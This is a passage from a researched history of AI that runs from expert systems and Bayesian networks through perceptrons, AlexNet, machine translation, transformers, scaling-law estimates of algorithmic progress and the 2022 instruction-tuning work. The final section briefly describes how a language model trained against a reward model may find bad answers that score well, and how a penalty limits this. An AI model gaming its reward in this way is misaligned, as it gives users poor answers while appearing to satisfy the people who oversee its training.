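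Even this winter did not affect everyone. Haigh found no sign that universities stopped teaching AI, and in South Korea both funding and publications rose in the late 1980s and early 1990s. He warns that the familiar story is mostly American and British.

### Business logic and Bayesian networks

Part of the decline was a change of name. According to Communications of the ACM, vendors in the 1990s sold automation with written rules as "business logic", and similar rules became central to network security. A program that checks loan applications against a bank's policies would have counted as an expert system in 1985 but might have been called ordinary business software ten years later. IntelliCorp, a company Feigenbaum co-founded, moved from expert systems to object-oriented programming, which was a better fit for its product, according to Software Memories' *AI memories*. Counts of the phrase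 "expert system" therefore exaggerate how far the use of rules declined.

MYCIN's certainty factors later fared less well. Judea Pearl, of the University of California, Los Angeles, developed an alternative called a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node stands for something uncertain, such as a disease or a test result, and each arrow stands for a direct influence. Every node has a table of its probabilities for each combination of values of the nodes pointing to it. When a user enters an observation, the program recalculates the other probabilities with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability given new evidence.

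Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 patients have an infection, and that a laboratory test is positive for 90 per cent of infected patients and 10 per cent of the others. Then 180 infected and 80 uninfected patients test positive, so a patient who tests positive has a 69 per cent chance of being infected. If two rules both rely on this result and the program treats them as independent evidence, it applies the same update twice. This leaves 162 infected and 8 uninfected patients and raises the probability to 95 per cent, which would be correct only if there had been two independent tests. In a Bayesian network, both conclusions depend on the same node, so the test counts once and the probability stays at 69 per cent.

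The diagram also keeps the number of probabilities manageable. Thirty yes-or-no variables have more than a billion possible combinations. If no variable has more than three others pointing to it, each table needs at most eight numbers, or 240 in total.

David Heckerman at Stanford used Pearl's framework for PATHFINDER, which diagnosed lymph-node diseases. A History of AI reports that the system covered 60 conditions and 130 symptoms and was as accurate as the leading expert whose knowledge it contained. Probability theory improved how programs combined evidence, but PATHFINDER still depended on a specialist for its knowledge.

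Poor handling of uncertainty probably did little to cause the commercial decline. Configuring a computer involves hardly any uncertainty, and Pearl's main book on Bayesian networks appeared in 1988, after the market had turned. But the probabilistic approach changed research greatly. Stuart Russell, co-author of the textbook that became standard after 1995, says leading researchers adopted it within a few years.

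Speech researchers at IBM had meanwhile found a way to use probability with much less help from specialists. Since the 1970s, Fred Jelinek's group had been using large collections of text to estimate how likely one word was to follow another. When two words sounded alike, the program could select the one that better fitted the words around it. Much of the text came from 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself in an antitrust case.

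By 1984, IBM's system could reliably transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although a mainframe needed all night to process one sentence. The system had no facts about the world, which AI researchers had generally assumed such work required. For example, a program would seem to need to know that fruit flies exist to parse "fruit flies like a banana" correctly. By about 1992, statistical methods had replaced handwritten rules in mainstream research on parsing, helped by rapidly falling processor and storage costs.

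## Neural networks and the image-recognition result of 2012

Neural networks, like statistical parsers, learn from examples instead of following handwritten rules. Researchers had been experimenting with them since the 1950s, and the approach went out of fashion twice before a network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest in 2012 by almost ten percentage points.

### The perceptron and exclusive-or

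The American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron in the late 1950s. Its core is a single unit that multiplies each input by a number, called its weight, and adds the results. The output is 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the weights after each mistake on an example. If the output is 0 but should be 1, training raises the weights of the inputs that are on, and in the opposite case it lowers them.

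In *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved that some tasks defeat such a unit however long anyone trains it. The simplest is exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. With weights w1 and w2 and threshold t, the unit would have to meet four conditions:

| Inputs | Correct output | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| both off | 0 | 0 ≤ t |
| only the first on | 1 | w1 > t |
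| only the second on | 1 | w2 > t |
| both on | 0 | w1 + w2 ≤ t |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w1 + w2 > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least as large as t, so w1 + w2 exceeds t, which contradicts the last condition.

An extra detector lets the unit compute exclusive-or. Rosenblatt's perceptrons had a layer of fixed detectors in front of the trained unit. If one of them comes on only when both inputs are on, the unit can give the right answer in all four cases, with a weight of −2 for this detector, a weight of 1 for each input and a threshold of 0.5. Exclusive-or is the smallest case of parity, the task of telling whether an odd number of inputs is on. Minsky and Papert proved that parity needs at least one detector connected to every input, so this solution requires a larger detector as inputs are added. They found a similar obstacle to telling whether a figure is all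 in one piece.

A network with several trained layers can develop its own detectors, and the proofs did not rule this out. But Minsky and Papert suspected that the extension to several layers would be "sterile", and nobody in the 1960s knew how to train such networks efficiently.

In the usual story, the book ended most work on neural networks for over a decade. The sociologist Olazaran argues that this "official" reading of the debate came out of the rise of symbolic AI, the tradition of logic and written rules, which had its own system for allocating resources. Researchers rewrote the official history when neural networks revived in the late 1980s. Papert (1988), who admitted he was not neutral, likened the standard version to a fairy tale about two sisters, one natural and one artificial.

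Hardware was another obstacle. A reader of the online essay *The Perceptron Controversy* commented that early computers saved money by running every program on one small arithmetic unit, while special-purpose neural network hardware would have needed far more circuitry than people could probably afford. An anonymous comment is weak evidence, but later events support it, since large networks arrived only a quarter of a century after researchers had a good way to train them. The book may have hastened the decline, but it was probably not the only cause.

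### Backpropagation and convolutional networks

That training procedure was backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the network's error, starting at the output and working backwards. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised it in 1986, although others had discovered the basic idea earlier.

Suppose a tiny network multiplies an input of 2 by a weight of 0.5 to get a hidden value of 1, then multiplies that by a weight of 3 to get an output of 3. The correct output is 5. Raising the second weight by 0.01 raises the output by 0.01. Raising the first weight by 0.01 raises the hidden value by 0.02 and the output by three times as much, 0.06. The first weight has six times the effect, so it gets six times the correction. In a deeper network, the program multiplies such effects together layer by layer, using the chain rule from calculus.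 The units must respond gradually, because with a hard threshold a small change to a weight usually leaves the output unchanged.

Yann LeCun, who had worked with Hinton in Toronto before joining Bell Labs in 1988, used backpropagation to train convolutional networks. These apply a small grid of weights, called a filter, at every position in an image. For example, a filter with weights of −1 and +1 for neighbouring pixels gives zero in a uniform area and a large value where a dark pixel is next to a bright one. The network learns the weights itself, and because it uses the same ones everywhere, it doesn't have to learn to detect edges separately in each part of the image.

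According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, banks were using LeCun's technology to read cheques by the mid-1990s, and at one point it read more than 10 per cent of cheques deposited in the United States. It did much worse on larger, more complex images. Many researchers moved to support vector machines, which separate categories by finding the boundary with the widest margin between them. As with expert systems, the product continued to work for its customers while researchers lost interest in the method.

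### ImageNet

Fei-Fei Li, then at Princeton, thought image recognition needed far more data. In 2007 she began to collect photographs for about 22,000 kinds of object, such as ambulances and zucchini. She and her student Jia Deng calculated that undergraduates would need more than 18 years to select and label them. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for hiring people to do small tasks, cut this to two years, and three people checked each of the 14 million images.

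The ImageNet dataset appeared in 2009 and attracted little attention, so Li turned part of it into an annual contest with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. Each program could make five guesses per test image, and its "top-5 error" was the share of images for which all five were wrong.

The winning programs of 2010 and 2011 used support vector machines rather than neural networks. They took measurements that people had designed, such as the directions of edges around many points in an image, and condensed them into a long list of numbers, which the support vector machines used to assign the image to a category. People had therefore decided in advance what the programs should look for, much as knowledge engineers had decided which rules an expert system needed.

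### How AlexNet worked

In 2012, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described AlexNet in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. The network learned directly from the colour values of the pixels. It had five convolutional layers, followed by three layers in which every unit was connected to every unit of the previous layer.

The first layer applies 96 filters, each 11 by 11 pixels, in steps of four pixels. With three colour values per pixel, a filter has 363 weights, so the layer has fewer than 35,000. If every unit had a separate connection to every pixel, the layer would need roughly 40 billion weights. Later layers apply filters to the results of earlier ones, which lets them respond to combinations of edges and colours. After some layers, the network keeps only the largest value in each 3-by-3 neighbourhood, which makes the exact position of a feature matter less.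 The last layer produces a probability for each of the 1,000 categories.

Most earlier networks had used S-shaped functions that flatten out for large positive or negative sums. On the flat parts, changing a weight hardly affects the output, so backpropagation makes only tiny corrections. AlexNet used rectified linear units, which output the sum itself if it is positive and zero if it isn't. In a test, a smaller network reached the same training error six times as fast with these units as with S-shaped functions.

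AlexNet had 60 million adjustable numbers, or parameters, so it could easily have memorised peculiarities of its training images, a problem known as overfitting. Krizhevsky and his co-authors countered this in two main ways. They trained the network on random patches of the photographs and their mirror images, which multiplied the number of examples by 2,048, though many were nearly identical. They also used dropout, which switches off each unit in two of the final layers with a probability of one half each time the network processes a training example. A unit then can't depend on any particular other unit, so it has to learn something useful in combination with many different sets of units. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps.

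Training took five to six days on two graphics processors, which Nvidia had designed for video games. Such chips do many simple calculations at once, and training a network consists largely of simple calculations. According to Understanding AI, they were hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor, so the same training might otherwise have taken years. The network was too large for the memory of one graphics processor, so the researchers divided it between the two.

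Backpropagation and convolutional networks were more than twenty years old by 2012. Rectified units came from earlier work by Nair and Hinton, and Nvidia had made its graphics processors programmable for general purposes in 2006. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the University of Amsterdam had already used a graphics processor in the 2011 contest, to train a support vector machine. Dropout was new, but the larger difference was scale. LeCun's 1998 document-reading network had seven layers and 60,000 parameters, while AlexNet had only one more layer but a thousand times as many parameters.

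Krizhevsky and colleagues also measured several smaller improvements. Using a second processor, which allowed a larger network, lowered the top-5 error by 1.2 percentage points. Balancing the outputs of neighbouring filters lowered it by another 1.2, and overlapping the 3-by-3 neighbourhoods lowered it by 0.3. Even if these effects add up, they explain less than a third of AlexNet's lead. The researchers give no figure for dropout, but they report substantial overfitting without it. Depth also mattered, since removing any one of the five convolutional layers made the results worse, even though these layers hold only about 4 per cent of the parameters by the layer sizes the researchers list.

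### The contest results

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Next-best team | Fall in the winning error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and two universities | 28.2% | 33.6% | |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% | 31.0% | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 26.2% | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 13.0% | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 7.3% | 43% |

Without additional training images, AlexNet had an error rate of 16.4 per cent in 2012, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up, a University of Tokyo team using the older approach. The often-quoted figure of 15.3 per cent is for an entry that used additional images, so it is not a fair comparison with the runner-up. The organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011 and changed 90 more in 2012, so comparisons between these years are less exact. The changes can't explain AlexNet's lead in 2012, because all the teams that year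 had the same test. On the 2010 test images, a version of AlexNet had an error rate of 17.0 per cent, compared with 28.2 per cent for that year's winner.

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* applies the years-of-progress measure to these results. The winning error fell by 2.4 points between 2010 and 2011 and by 9.4 points between 2011 and 2012. At the earlier rate, a fall of 9.4 points would have taken 3.9 years. It took one, so AlexNet was about three years ahead of the trend. The other two ways of measuring error put it somewhat further ahead:

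| Measure | Gain, 2010–2011 | Gain, 2011–2012 | Years of earlier progress | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2.4 points | 9.4 points | 3.9 | about 3 |
| Halvings of the error rate | 0.13 | 0.65 | 5.1 | about 4 |
| Images per error | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6.7 | about 6 |

AI Impacts therefore found no jump of ten years or more. That is a surprisingly small result for the event that most histories treat as the start of modern AI, partly because there was limited error left to remove. At 2.4 points a year, the remaining error of 25.8 per cent equalled less than eleven years of progress, so even a perfect program would have fallen just short of ten years ahead on the first measure. On the other two measures, AlexNet would have needed an error of about 10 or 13 per cent to count as a ten-year jump.

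A more serious objection is that the trend consists of one interval between two contests. AI Impacts calls the shape of the earlier curve "entirely ambiguous", and the estimate is very sensitive to the 2011 result. If that year's winner had an error rate of 27 per cent, AlexNet would have been almost eight years ahead of the trend, but with 24 per cent it would have been less than one year ahead. The first years of a contest may also be unusual because teams are still learning how to do well in it. The Tokyo team cut its error by 8.6 points in 2011 and 9.8 points in 2012 without a neural network, and still finished far behind AlexNet. A team that was catching up could therefore cut its error by nine points, but no leader had done so.

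A longer record might show that AlexNet's improvement reached the ten-year threshold. This would be so if the leading error had been falling by 0.85 points a year or less, about a third of the measured rate. Such a slow long-term trend is quite possible, since Li was disappointed with the progress in the first two contests. But PASCAL VOC, the main earlier contest, had only 20 categories, so its scores can't simply be added to the series. The estimate of three to six years is reasonable for the available data, but those data don't rule out a jump of ten years.

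The years after 2012 give better evidence that the rate of progress changed. The winning error rate fell by 9 per cent in 2011 and by at least 29 per cent in each of the next four contests. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists winning error rates of 3.57 per cent in 2015, 47 per cent lower than the year before, and 2.25 per cent in 2017, after which the classification contest ended. The proportional improvements in 2014 and 2015 were larger than AlexNet's. The superconductors of 1987 were similar, in that the faster progress after the discovery mattered more than the first gain. More effort also contributed. Russakovsky and colleagues report that 24 teams entered in 2013, more than in the previous three years combined, and that 36 entered in 2014, almost all with convolutional networks. Google had by then paid $44 million for the company that Hinton and his two students had set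 up.

AlexNet may also have been the first program to outperform untrained people at classifying ImageNet images. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020), five people without special training had a median error of 19 per cent, and AlexNet was the first program to do better. The five were the researchers and some friends, so the figure is only a rough guide. By 2015, a network had also beaten the 5.1 per cent error of a person who had practised on the categories. But beating people at naming 1,000 chosen categories is a much narrower achievement than seeing as well as they do.

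### Speech recognition and the size of networks

Speech recognition improved at about the same time, so AlexNet's success was probably not peculiar to one contest. Most speech recognisers used a hidden Markov model to track the order of the sounds and a Gaussian mixture model to score how well each short slice of the recording matched a particular sound. Researchers had tried using neural networks for the scoring two decades earlier, but those networks had only one hidden layer and were not good enough to displace the mixture models.

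Groups at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM replaced the mixture models with networks of several hidden layers. Hinton, Deng and colleagues collected the results in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (2012). The errors are percentages of words, except Bing's, which are percentages of sentences.

| Task | Hours of training speech | Error with mixture model | Error with deep network |
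|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard telephone conversations | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% |
| English broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% |
| Bing voice search | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% |
| Google voice input | 5,870 (more for the mixture model) | 16.0% | 12.3% |
| YouTube videos | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% |

The error rate fell by a third on Switchboard but by only 7 per cent on broadcast news, so the gain depended heavily on the task. On Switchboard, the older method needed 2,000 hours of speech, more than six times as much as the neural network, and several passes over each recording to reach an error rate of 18.6 per cent. Most of the improvement came from depth. A network with one hidden layer had an error rate of 25.7 per cent, while one with seven hidden layers and the same number of parameters had a rate of 19.6 per cent. Most of the rest came from matching the training labels more accurately to the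 sound.

These figures compare methods at one time, so without an earlier trend we can't calculate how many years of progress the change represents. But it was less sudden than the change in the image contest. Deep networks began to succeed on a smaller speech test in 2009, and the more ambitious experiments followed over the next few years. Hinton and colleagues consider the biggest advance in the history of speech recognition to be a procedure for training hidden Markov models, introduced nearly four decades earlier.

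The size of neural networks did not jump in 2012 either. The parameter counts of 139 machine-learning systems from 1952 to 2021 show no break that year, although the data are noisy and the selection is biased. The thousandfold difference between LeCun's network and AlexNet is compatible with steady growth, since it means a doubling about every 17 months over 14 years. But parameter counts are an imperfect guide to compute, because a convolutional network applies each filter more times to a larger image.

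If networks had been growing steadily, the contest result may have been abrupt partly because of who took part. Understanding AI reports that Hinton's team was the first to enter a deep neural network. If someone had entered smaller ones in 2010 and 2011, those networks might have lost by a shrinking margin and made the 2012 result look much less sudden. The record of winners shows only the year in which the new approach overtook the old one, not any progress it made before then.

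## From machine translation to the transformer

Machine translation has a longer history than image recognition. American government agencies began funding research on it in the 1950s, mainly to read Soviet science. Researchers have since moved from handwritten rules to statistical methods, then to recurrent neural networks, and then to the transformer, which chatbots and many image generators now also use.

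### Rule-based translation and the ALPAC report

Early systems looked up each word in a dictionary and applied handwritten rules for endings and word order. They had great trouble with words that have several meanings. The Russian word *luk* can mean "onion" or "bow", so one system printed "onion/bow" in a list of plants. Another turned cells of different tissues into "cages of different fabrics", and a third turned guinea pigs into "maritime piglets".

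These samples come from ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966), the report of a committee that advised the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation. In one of its experiments, 18 Harvard students who knew no Russian used a nine-point scale to rate the intelligibility of sentences from six translations of a Russian book. The three human translations averaged between 7.4 and 8.3, and the three machine translations between 4.7 and 5.7. A score of 5 meant that a reader could work out the general idea only after considerable study.

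Editors could correct the output, but that removed the savings. The Air Force paid $36 per 1,000 Russian words for edited machine translation, while outside contractors charged $33. A government translation service produced better work for $16 per 1,000 English words. The service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. ALPAC concluded that nobody had achieved useful machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of it.

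The evidence supported this conclusion for Russian scientific texts and American government readers. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, objects that the committee ignored other languages and the needs of business. The committee also compared general-purpose systems, two of them still experimental, with a 1954 demonstration by Georgetown University and IBM. The demonstration produced more readable output, but its developers had built it to handle only a restricted set of sentences.

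Hutchins says the report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years. Nelson (1967) named the University of Texas, Georgetown and the CIA among the few American institutions that still had projects. According to The Scientist's *Machine Translation Resurrected*, the National Science Foundation paid no further attention to the subject until 1985. But the decline began before the report came out, with the end of projects at Harvard, Michigan and Washington. The committee had also recommended spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on the computational study of language. Its often-quoted figure of $20 million spent on machine translation over the previous decade is probably too high. Hutchins puts the total nearer $12 million or $13 million, because much of the money seems to have gone to computer equipment.

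### Statistical and neural translation

In the late 1980s, IBM researchers applied to translation the statistical approach that had worked for speech. They used the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. To translate a French sentence f, their program looked for the English sentence e with the highest value of

P(e) × P(f | e)

The first factor is the probability that e occurs in English, and the second is the probability that a translator would turn e into f. In the Russian example, both "onion" and "bow" match *luk*, but "peas, onion, beans" is much more likely to occur in English than "peas, bow, beans", so the first factor is enough to select "onion" without a rule about vegetables.

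Neural translation became competitive in 2014, when Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le at Google used one recurrent network to read a sentence and another to write the translation. In 2017, Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*. By then, researchers usually measured translation quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many of the short word sequences in a machine translation also appear in a human one.

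| Change of method | Measure | Older method | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules to statistics (Systran and IBM's Candide, 1993) | Fluency, from 0 to 1 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| The same systems | Preservation of meaning, from 0 to 1 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Statistics to neural networks (2014) | BLEU, English to French | 33.3 | 34.8 |
| Recurrent networks to the transformer (2017) | BLEU, English to German | 26.3 | 28.4 |

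None of these gains is as striking as AlexNet's. In DARPA's 1993 tests, the statistical system wrote smoother English than the older system but preserved less of the meaning. The 2014 network beat its statistical rival by only 1.5 points. Neural systems then improved quickly, and in 2016 Google reported that its new system made 60 per cent fewer errors on average than its statistical one, though the company ran the comparison itself and used fairly simple sentences. The transformer's score is for a single network, while the older score of 26.3 is for several recurrent networks combined.

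### How attention works

A recurrent network reads one word at a time and, after each word, updates a list of numbers that has to summarise everything it has read so far. The most common type, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), also learns which parts of the list to keep and which to overwrite, but details from the start of a long sentence can still get lost.

Attention gives the network direct access to every word. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added it to a recurrent translation system in 2014, and the transformer kept attention but dropped the recurrence. For each word, the network calculates a query, a key and a value, each of which is a list of numbers. The query represents the information the word needs, the key represents the kind of information it offers, and the value contains the information itself. If the rows of the tables Q, K and V hold these lists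 for all the words, then

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of words, and d is the length of each key. Softmax turns the scores for each word into positive weights that add up to 1. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of the results.

Suppose the query for "bows" in the sentence "archers draw bows" is (1, 1, 1, 1). To get each score, the network multiplies the query and each word's key entry by entry and adds the results. It then divides each score by the square root of d, which is 2 because d is 4.

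| Word | Key | Score | Score ÷ 2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| archers | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (1, 0) |
| draw | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (0, 1) |
| bows | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (1, 1) |

The new list for "bows" is the weighted sum of the values, (0.76, 0.33). Two thirds of the weight falls on "archers", which lets later layers distinguish a weapon from a ribbon. The formula divides by √d because scores tend to grow with the length of the lists. Without this division, softmax would often put nearly all the weight on one word, and backpropagation would make only tiny corrections. The formula does not account for word order, so transformers add information about each word's position.

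The transformer's main practical advantage is that it can process a whole passage at once during training. A recurrent network can't process the third word until it has finished the second, so a passage of 1,000 words takes 1,000 steps in sequence. In a transformer layer, the queries, keys and values depend only on the layer's input, so a computer can calculate them for all 1,000 words together and compare every pair in one matrix multiplication. The training text already contains the correct next words, so the network can be trained to predict all of them at the same time, as long as each prediction gives no weight to the words that come after it. The layers still have to run in order, but there are usually far fewer layers than words.

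This suits graphics processors, and Vaswani and his colleagues trained their best English–French model in three and a half days on eight of them. But the number of word pairs grows with the square of the text's length, so 1,000 words produce a million scores. A transformer also has to write new text one word at a time, because each word depends on the ones before it.

### Scaling laws and the 22,000-fold estimate

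Researchers soon trained transformers to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in any kind of text. They measure these models by loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over many tokens. A lower loss is better, and a loss of 5.3 is roughly equivalent to giving the correct token one chance in 200.

In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this scaling law for the loss:

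L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The first term is the irreducible loss, which remains because text is never fully predictable. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so developers with a fixed amount of compute must choose between a larger model and more text. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had published an earlier scaling law in 2020. For a hundredfold increase in compute, they recommended a model about 29 times as large but only 3.5 times as much text. Hoffmann's team recommended increasing both about tenfold, and named the model they trained this way Chinchilla.

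Compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed for the same performance. For example, by 2019 developers could match AlexNet's accuracy with one forty-fourth of the training compute. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated this gain from about 230 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They fitted a scaling law in which better methods make each parameter and token more effective every year. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, but that growth in compute contributed even more to progress.

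Later researchers have summarised this result as a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. But Ho and his co-authors assumed that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. They also tried versions in which the exponents could change, and these fitted the historical data almost as well, so experiments were needed to distinguish between the two assumptions.

### The experiments on recurrent networks and transformers

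Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT ran such experiments for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, published in November 2025 and since revised. They began with ablations, removing or replacing one component at a time in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from changing where the network rescales its intermediate numbers. A newer procedure for adjusting the weights gave a 1.67-fold gain, a newer way of encoding word positions 1.44-fold, and a newer activation function 1.17-fold. Changing how the size of the weight adjustments varies during training made a difference of less than 5 per cent.

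The gains also overlapped. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four post-2017 changes together, the transformer lost only a factor of 1.33, while multiplying the losses from reversing each change separately predicted 3.55. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than in a Model T. All the tested changes, including the switch from an LSTM to a transformer, together gave a 7.9-fold gain. Adding generous estimates from other research for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and networks that use only some of their parameters at a time brought the total to about 76-fold, which is still almost 300 times smaller than 22,000.

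They then trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes on the same web text. At a loss of 5.3, the transformers were 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTMs, and at a loss of 4.4 they were 29 times as efficient. The transformers' advantage therefore grew with compute. Modern and 2017-style transformers, by contrast, improved with scale at almost the same rate.

The fitted power laws show why a small lead can become a large one. Let x be the part of the loss above the irreducible level, which the researchers set at 1.9, and let C be the number of training operations:

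Transformer: x = 86.2 × C^−0.093

LSTM: x = 39.7 × C^−0.067

To find the compute needed for a particular x, solve each equation for C. For the transformer, this gives C = (86.2/x)^(1/0.093).

| Loss above the irreducible level | Transformer operations | LSTM operations | Transformer's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 2.0 × 10^13 | 2.7 × 10^13 | 1.4-fold |
| 3.4 | 1.3 × 10^15 | 8.5 × 10^15 | 7-fold |
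| 2.5 | 3.4 × 10^16 | 8.4 × 10^17 | 25-fold |
| 1.0 | 6.5 × 10^20 | 7.3 × 10^23 | 1,100-fold |

The middle rows correspond to the reported gains of 7.9 and 29, but differ slightly because the published exponents are rounded. Halving x takes about 1,700 times as much compute with a transformer and 31,000 times as much with an LSTM, so each halving multiplies the transformer's advantage by 18. A researcher who compared the two only at the scale of the first row could reasonably have decided the transformer wasn't worth the trouble. In 1966 small experiments had misled people in the opposite direction, making machine translation look easier than it was.

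Gundlach and colleagues extended their results to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their estimate for notable models in 2023. At that scale, replacing LSTMs with transformers sized by Kaplan's rule gave a 352-fold gain. Moving from Kaplan's balance of model size and data to Hoffmann's gave another 3.7-fold gain, and the remaining changes gave 2.6-fold. Before rounding, these factors multiply to about 3,360. Because the gains multiply, their shares of the total are calculated on a log scale, where the transformer accounts for 72 per cent, the rebalancing for 16 and everything else for 12. The first two changes, whose gains depend on scale, together account for 88 per cent.

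This also means that the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger transformers of the same design gains about 63 per cent in efficiency each year when compared with an LSTM, but shows no progress when compared with an ordinary transformer, because its advantage stays constant at twofold.

### How far the reconstruction can be trusted

The experiments were small, with at most 29 million parameters for the transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs. The largest LSTM run used about 10^17 operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The 2023 figure is roughly 100,000 times higher, and even the 29-fold gain appears to be extrapolated slightly beyond the LSTM measurements.

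Small errors in the exponents therefore change the total greatly. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25 per cent in either direction, while keeping the loss at 10^16 operations fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of it, so the conclusion that progress was concentrated in a few changes is much more reliable than the figure of 3,360.

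The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but have published little on scaling LSTMs. They also followed an earlier recipe that propagated each LSTM's errors back over only 32 tokens, while the transformers could use all 128 tokens of a training passage. On the other hand, counting operations leaves out the benefit of the transformer's parallel training, which saves time rather than arithmetic.

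The 22,000-fold figure is no more certain. Ho and colleagues gave a range of about 5 to 14 months for each halving, which over eleven years means a gain of between about 700-fold and almost 90 million-fold. Parker Whitfill has argued that the historical data exaggerate progress because newer methods tend to appear in models with more compute. Correcting for this might reduce the estimate about tenfold, to slightly below 3,360. But *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models on a common scale of ability and found somewhat faster efficiency gains than earlier work had.

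*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the switch from LSTMs can't explain any of this gain. The figure is hard to reconcile with the MIT reconstruction, in which all the other changes together give only about a tenfold gain, even at 2023 levels of compute. The 700-fold figure covers three more years and measures time instead of operations, but those differences would have to explain a factor of about 70. Better training data may account for some of it, since the MIT team ran no experiments on data.

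The eight-month halving time also allows a rough conversion of the transformer's gain into years of progress. At a loss of 5.3, the 7.9-fold gain equals about two years. At 2017 compute levels, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 77-fold gain, which equals a little over four years. The 352-fold gain at 2023 levels equals between five and six years. All three are well below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. But the halving time comes from data that include the transformer, so progress before 2017 was probably slower and the jump equal to more years of progress.

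## The generative AI step of 2022

Generative AI refers to programs that produce text, images or other material on request. Most of the public first used it in 2022, when several image generators came out and the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Researchers had published the main methods behind these products by the spring of 2022, and OpenAI was already selling language models closely related to the one in ChatGPT.

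| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2020 | OpenAI introduces GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion parameters |
| December 2021 | Researchers publish latent diffusion, a cheaper way to generate images |
| January 2022 | OpenAI releases InstructGPT, and Google researchers publish step-by-step prompting |
| Early 2022 | OpenAI finishes training the language model on which it later builds ChatGPT |
| April to August 2022 | The image generators DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion reach users |
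| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |

### Training on human preferences

A language model trained on web text learns to continue a passage, which differs from doing what a user asks. When OpenAI researchers asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced three more story ideas. Users could often avoid such failures by wording the prompt (the text they give the model) more carefully, but this took skill.

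*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's three-stage remedy. In the first stage, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 further on about 13,000 of these examples. Contractors had also written most of the prompts.

In the second stage, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. The researchers used rankings for about 33,000 prompts to train a separate network, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The difference between two scores determines the predicted probability that a person would prefer answer A to answer B:

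P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 2 points more than B, the predicted probability that the contractor chooses A is 88 per cent. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the contractor's choice, so it is 0.13 if the contractor chose A and 2.13 if the contractor chose B. Training therefore corrects the scores much more in the second case. Ranking is also an efficient way to collect data, since one ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons.

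The third stage uses reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. The language model answers about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody has to read these answers, which saves labour but creates a risk. The reward model only imitates the contractors' judgement, so the language model may find bad answers that happen to score well. To limit this, the researchers subtracted a penalty:

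reward = r − β × ln(p_new / p_old)

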